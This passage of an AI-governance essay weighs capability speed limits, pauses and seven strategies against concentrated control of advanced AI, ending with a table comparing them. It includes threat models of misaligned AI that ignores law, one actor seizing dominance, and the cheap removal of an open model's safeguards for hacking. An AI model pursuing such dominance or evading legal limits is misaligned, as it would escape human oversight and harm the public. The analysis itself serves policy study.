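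Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity reflects only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), at about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

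Such a rule would also change what companies do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's worry that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They might also use the wait to find better ways to train models, and capability could then jump as soon as the limit loosened.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behave similarly, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they would, especially once companies had a strong reason to find other ways to improve. But a year at half speed would delay AI by six months, which is longer than any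 delay in the AI Futures Project's table. Kaplan's objections are therefore a good reason to supplement a limit with other measures, such as tests of finished models, rather than to have no limit.

The harder problem is getting every important developer to accept a limit and keep to it. *How to Make the Future Better* describes the United States and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to speed up if the other slows down. MacAskill is hopeful because the countries would make this choice repeatedly and could probably detect cheating through spying. Their leaders might also both dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since so much change could make them lose power. But he warns that if AI was improving fast enough, one country might overtake the other before the other noticed. A limit should therefore be easier to maintain if countries agree on it before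 AI research speeds up much further.

### Choices that cost less to delay

Governments can delay some irreversible decisions without delaying medical progress. MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space, for example through a clause in new space laws requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Waiting a century would use up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, and people could learn a great deal in that time. The main danger is that somebody might claim resources in space first, so countries would need to agree on the rule before anyone could.

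The timing of a pause matters for superintelligence. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the system they were about to release, and might learn more in a month than in a year of studying weaker ones. But spies would also have more reason to steal it, and its owners would be more tempted to use it. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

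An earlier pause, like the one in Plan A, would be safer in that respect, and it might not lead to many more deaths. If large numbers of expert-level AI systems could cure most diseases, people could get much of the medical benefit while they decided whether to build anything more powerful.

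## How strategies against consolidation fail

Waiting to decide is worthwhile only if nobody takes control in the meantime. People have proposed at least seven ways to stop control over AI from passing to fewer actors, one of which relies on threats. None works in every situation, and some can produce the dominance they are meant to prevent.

### One national project or several

A government could merge its AI companies into a single project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for AGI. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find it very unclear whether merging would be better than keeping several projects, but they guess it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

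Several projects can check one another. Each employs experts who might expose a hidden loyalty in a rival's model, and each has to sell good models to keep its customers, so the public can use them too. A single project could promise to share its models and accept outside oversight. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that this would be a matter of policy, whereas competing companies have to sell to survive. A government could therefore break that promise much more easily.

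Having several projects creates a race between them, which may leave each with too little time for safety. Hadshar and Davidson think that regulation could prevent much of the harm and that companies also compete to look responsible. Merging American companies might not slow the race with China. Pooling their computing power might give the United States a big enough lead to slow down at the crucial moment, but the merger might also prompt China to merge its own companies and try harder to steal American models.

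The risk of theft is the best argument for merging AI projects. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of having a model stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project would be safer unless its risk exceeded 41%. It could afford much better security, but thieves would also have far more reason to target it. Theft does keep the victim from extending its lead over rivals, so someone who fears a dominant power more than terrorists may worry less about theft.

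Keeping several AI projects running fails to prevent consolidation if they all have to obey the same government, as the export controls of June 2026 suggested they might. It backfires if AI is hard to align and the race leads one developer to skip the necessary alignment work, since one misaligned system could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take the model away from customers who have already downloaded it. By contrast, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled.

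Some American firms already benefit from this independence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers or signed a commercial agreement with them, so the developers have unusually little leverage over either company.

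Even so, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint November report that American firms were becoming dependent on China. The committees' Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

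The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A downloaded model keeps working after its developer changes the licence for the next version, so Beijing could withhold improvements but couldn't switch the model off. Falling six months behind would still hurt, given how fast AI is improving. The chairmen's proposed remedy also relies on open weights. They want a national effort to build American open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

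Their argument about misuse is stronger. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the American government's standards institute also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open model for hacking so far. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Within weeks, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

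Five months' warning is much too short for a power station or waterworks, though it may be plenty for a browser that updates itself every few weeks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such facilities sometimes run software that nobody has patched for years. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This rule is hard to apply to AI because the same model may be excellent at both repairing software and breaking into it.

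Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so someone who wants to keep options open should be more cautious about releasing a dangerous model than about delaying its release. Open weights backfire when a model becomes dangerous before defenders are ready. They also stop spreading power if the developers who can afford to train the best models stop releasing the weights. That could happen fairly suddenly, because Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support.

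### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill told the podcast host Wiblin in February 2026 that an AGI project run by a coalition of democracies would be safer than one run by the United States alone. He argued that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that five are unlikely to all do so. Each member would also want the AI's constitution to forbid helping another member's leader seize power.

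How much protection this gives depends on what a member can do alone. The table assumes that each of five members has an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian.

| Who would have to become authoritarian for someone to misuse the AI | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any one member, if each has a full copy | 67% |
| The host country, if it has the only copy and all the chips | 20% |
| Any three members, if three must agree | 6% |
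| All five, if each has a veto | 0.03% |

If every member has a full copy, one of them is likely to misuse it, but the other four can resist with an equally good AI. If the host has everything, the coalition is hardly safer than a national project, whatever the voting rules in its treaty. The last two rows require members to share physical control, perhaps by dividing the weights or the data centres among several countries.

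As with the three blocs, a common cause of failure would undo much of this protection, and there is historical reason to expect one. Germany, Austria, Estonia and Latvia all became dictatorships in 1933 and 1934. If something similar brought down all five members in one case out of twenty, the figure in the last row would rise from 0.03% to about 5%.

A coalition can also become the dominant power itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first AGI project might turn into a world government even if a coalition runs it. *How to Make the Future Better* explains that the project would have to decide whose instructions the AI follows, and that the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If the AI's labour then grew to 99% of the economy, the board would control nearly everything. Wiblin told MacAskill that people had called such a project dystopian, partly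 because it might have to shut down its competitors, and MacAskill conceded that this was the main worry. He defends the coalition mainly as better than the purely American project he thinks would otherwise exist.

Countries outside the coalition may see no such improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to respond to an American bid for a monopoly with sabotage or worse, and an alliance of America's friends could look just as threatening to China. MacAskill proposes offering China guarantees and a share of the benefits. He argues that the United States should prefer 80% of an enormous prize to an 80% chance of all of it, because the average payoff is the same and it can't end up with nothing. This reasoning is good if both sides can enforce the promise, but China has no reason to settle for a promise that the coalition could break once it had superintelligence.

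A coalition therefore fails if one member controls the hardware, and it backfires if outsiders believe it intends to rule them.

### Chip production in several countries

No country can make the most advanced AI chips alone. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each supply essential or nearly essential parts of the process. *How to Make the Future Better* argues that this gives them substantial bargaining power, because the supply of chips would limit further progress in AI and new factories take years to build. They could strengthen their position by building more data centres, or factories for the best chips.

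Countries can spread chip production in two ways, with opposite effects on bargaining power. If each country controls a different stage, any of them can stop production, so each has a veto. If each country has its own complete set of factories, nobody has a veto, though a war in Taiwan would do much less damage to the world's supply. Duplicating factories is very expensive, but the United States and China both have strong reasons to pay for it, and doing so would gradually take away the smaller countries' influence.

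A veto on new chips also doesn't affect the chips a country already has. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows what happens when suppliers completely cut off a country whose stock would otherwise have grown at that rate.

| Time since the embargo began | Share of the computing power it would otherwise have had |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% |
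| 6 months | 63% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 16% |

An embargo by chip suppliers would barely slow the leader if better software took AI from human level to superintelligence in six months, but it could matter a lot if that took several years. Control of the chip supply is therefore useful for negotiating early, while everyone still expects to need more chips, but it is a poor last resort.

Smaller countries would also have to be willing to refuse a powerful ally. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and under American pressure the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. This is good evidence that controlling one stage of production can hold a country back, but so far that control has helped the United States, which already had the most computing power.

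More data centres in more countries also mean more places to defend. Chatham House reports that in early 2026 Iran targeted American companies' data centres in the Gulf states, partly to undermine those states' plans to diversify their economies through AI.

### Checks on control inside companies

A company can limit its leaders' power, for example by letting an independent body choose its directors or by preventing any one executive from secretly altering a model. Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026 shows how complicated it can become when an independent body chooses directors.

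Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company focused on benefiting humanity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trustees elect a majority of the board and may not own the company's shares directly. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, which suggests that the lack of control did not deter investors much.

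The trust's majority on the board is narrower than it sounds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect three. But for one of the trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the trust's choice and let employees decide. The trust therefore fully controls only three seats, the same number as the founders. If one of the trust's directors sided with the founders' three, those four would form a majority.

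Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that this arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits, but leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group. The founders' control lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. But they can give away most of their wealth without losing their votes, so their control could last for decades.

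The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended. If the people the trust is supposed to restrain can amend those powers, it will protect the public only while those people want it to. A stronger design would require someone outside the company to consent to any change, or at least require a long public delay before the change took effect. These safeguards would also make the trust harder to fix if its members turned out to be foolish, since trustees choose their own replacements.

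Formal authority can fail even when the rules that grant it stay the same. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. Anthropic's employees might similarly hesitate to back a director who wanted to halt a profitable model. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the company has also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which it would owe even if it stopped developing AI.

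These checks can restrain a reckless chief executive and perhaps keep one person from getting exclusive access to the best model. They do little about a government that gives the company orders, or a less careful company that overtakes it.

### Limits on claims to space resources

A country or company could dominate the others without fighting them if it claimed enough of the solar system. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so industry in space could go through about 30 more doublings than industry on Earth before it ran out of sunlight.

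Limiting expansion into space would help keep rivals evenly matched. If two blocs' industries double every year and one bloc is a year ahead, its industry is twice as large. If both must stay on Earth, the leader eventually runs out of room and the other bloc catches up a year later. If the leader can expand into space, it may stay ahead for another 30 years and could meanwhile claim the places its rival needs.

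*How to Make the Future Better* suggests several kinds of limit, from an outright ban on owning certain resources to a rule that other countries must approve each large claim. A limit could also take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Countries would give up almost nothing today, and they might agree easily because few people expect rapid expansion into space. But the trigger would leave little time to react. If the space economy doubled every year, it would match the Earth's less than seven years after reaching 1%, or less than seven months after if it doubled every month.

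Existing space law is a weak starting point for preventing consolidation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but is unclear about what private companies may take, and the United States lets its citizens own what they extract. A country can also leave the treaty with one year's notice. If SpaceX gives the United States nearly all the world's launch capacity, other countries will have no practical way to stop an American claim.

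Limits on the use of space fail when the country that most needs restraining is the only one that could enforce them. They backfire if careful countries obey and a careless one doesn't, because the careless one then gets all the resources there. To prevent that, several countries would need to be able to reach space and inspect what others were building there before the resources became valuable.

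### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to preserve a world of several powers. If one country seemed about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Every country would expect this, so none would try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because their victims would destroy them in return. Rivals would begin with spying and covert interference. They might escalate to open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort to physical attacks on data centres.

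They think this threat already exists, because big data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, but that countries would have to work to keep it stable. Governments would tell each other what they wouldn't tolerate, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their projects. The model is the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first. The standoff is supposed to gain time for a better agreement, not to last for decades.

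A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would decide that the United States had gone too far. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the limit, but this would be hard to apply because AI already speeds up research at companies such as Anthropic and will probably take over the rest gradually. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that once research was fully automated, rivals might have too little time to react.

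Rivals also can't see each other's progress clearly, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Spies notice 90% of real bids, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Real bids then cause alarms in 4.5% of years and false alarms occur in 9.5%, so about two alarms in three are false. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, more than four in five alarms would be real. Inspections are therefore essential, but MIRI points out that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

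Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed them down and never stopped either one. A few war games are weak evidence, but if sabotage only causes delay, the threat of it may not deter a country that thinks it can dominate the world.

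Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation thinks the threat is both hard to believe and dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with near-paranoia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain. Better security also protects models from theft and makes most of the other strategies safer, but it would make this one more likely to start a war.

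Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race itself creates these dangers. Countries will be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone has a theory of deterrence, so they should agree on rules. Deterrence can also work without an exact limit. Nobody knows exactly how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no country has tested this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side's ability to see and sabotage the other's projects isn't fixed, so governments could strengthen both abilities to make the standoff more stable.

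The reply is convincing about the temptation, since Iran's attacks in the Gulf show that a state will target data centres, at least once a war has begun. It is less convincing about stability. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to strike first, stay roughly level in AI, and protect their data centres and the rest of society. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, which they think would give leaders the most options in the long term.

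Mazarr wants to protect data centres and Hendrycks wants to leave them vulnerable, mainly because they disagree about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of uneven advances, none of which would let one country overpower the rest. If he is right, threatening war over any one of them would be reckless. But if a few months of automated research could produce a decisive advantage, a leading country with well-protected data centres might win. MIRI would avoid the problem by setting a limit much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see. That would mean giving up some of AI's benefits.

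Deterrence would prevent a new monopoly, but it would also preserve the existing balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States might not want to give up its chance to make the world more democratic. Countries without their own AI projects would have even less say, since they would have nothing to bargain with and no means of sabotage.

### How the strategies hold up

The table compares the seven strategies under four conditions. "E" marks judgements based at least partly on evidence, and "A" marks those based on argument alone.

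| Strategy | Very fast AI progress | Misaligned AI | Hostile rival | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several national projects | Weak: a small lead may become decisive (A) | Can backfire: racing leaves less time for safety (A) | Mixed: a rival can't disable them all at once, but has more to steal from (A) | Good: leading developers have stayed close (E) |
| Open weights | Weak: even a short lag may be too long (A) | Backfires: nobody can recall a bad model (A) | Mixed: they spread power, but attackers use them too (E) | Good: open models keep up and firms adopt them (E) |
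| Coalition of democracies | Weak unless it already exists (A) | Good if it ends a race (A) | Can backfire: outsiders may fear domination (A) | Good: members have time to renegotiate, as in Intelsat (E) |
| Chip production in several countries | Weak: existing chips may be enough (A) | Fair: suppliers could slow everyone down (A) | Fair: export bans have held China back, but not stopped it (E) | Good at first, then fades as others build factories (A) |
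| Checks inside companies | Weak: directors may find out too late (A) | Fair: directors could halt a release (A) | Little effect (A) | Mixed: staff can overrule a board (E) |
| Limits on space claims | Weak unless countries agree beforehand (A) | No effect once an AI can ignore the law (A) | Fails if the rival controls access to space (A) | Good: agreeing early costs little (A) |
| Threatened sabotage | Weak: rivals may notice too late (A) | Fair: it could delay dangerous projects (A) | Designed for this case, but may start a war (A) | Weak: no single step justifies an attack (A) |

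Only six of the 28 judgements have evidence behind them, and four of those six are about slow progress. Nobody has seen how any of these strategies performs when AI improves very fast or pursues goals of its own. In the first column, the best chance comes from arrangements that countries make in advance, such as a working coalition or a treaty on space. Countries would have to make these arrangements while progress still seemed too slow to require them.
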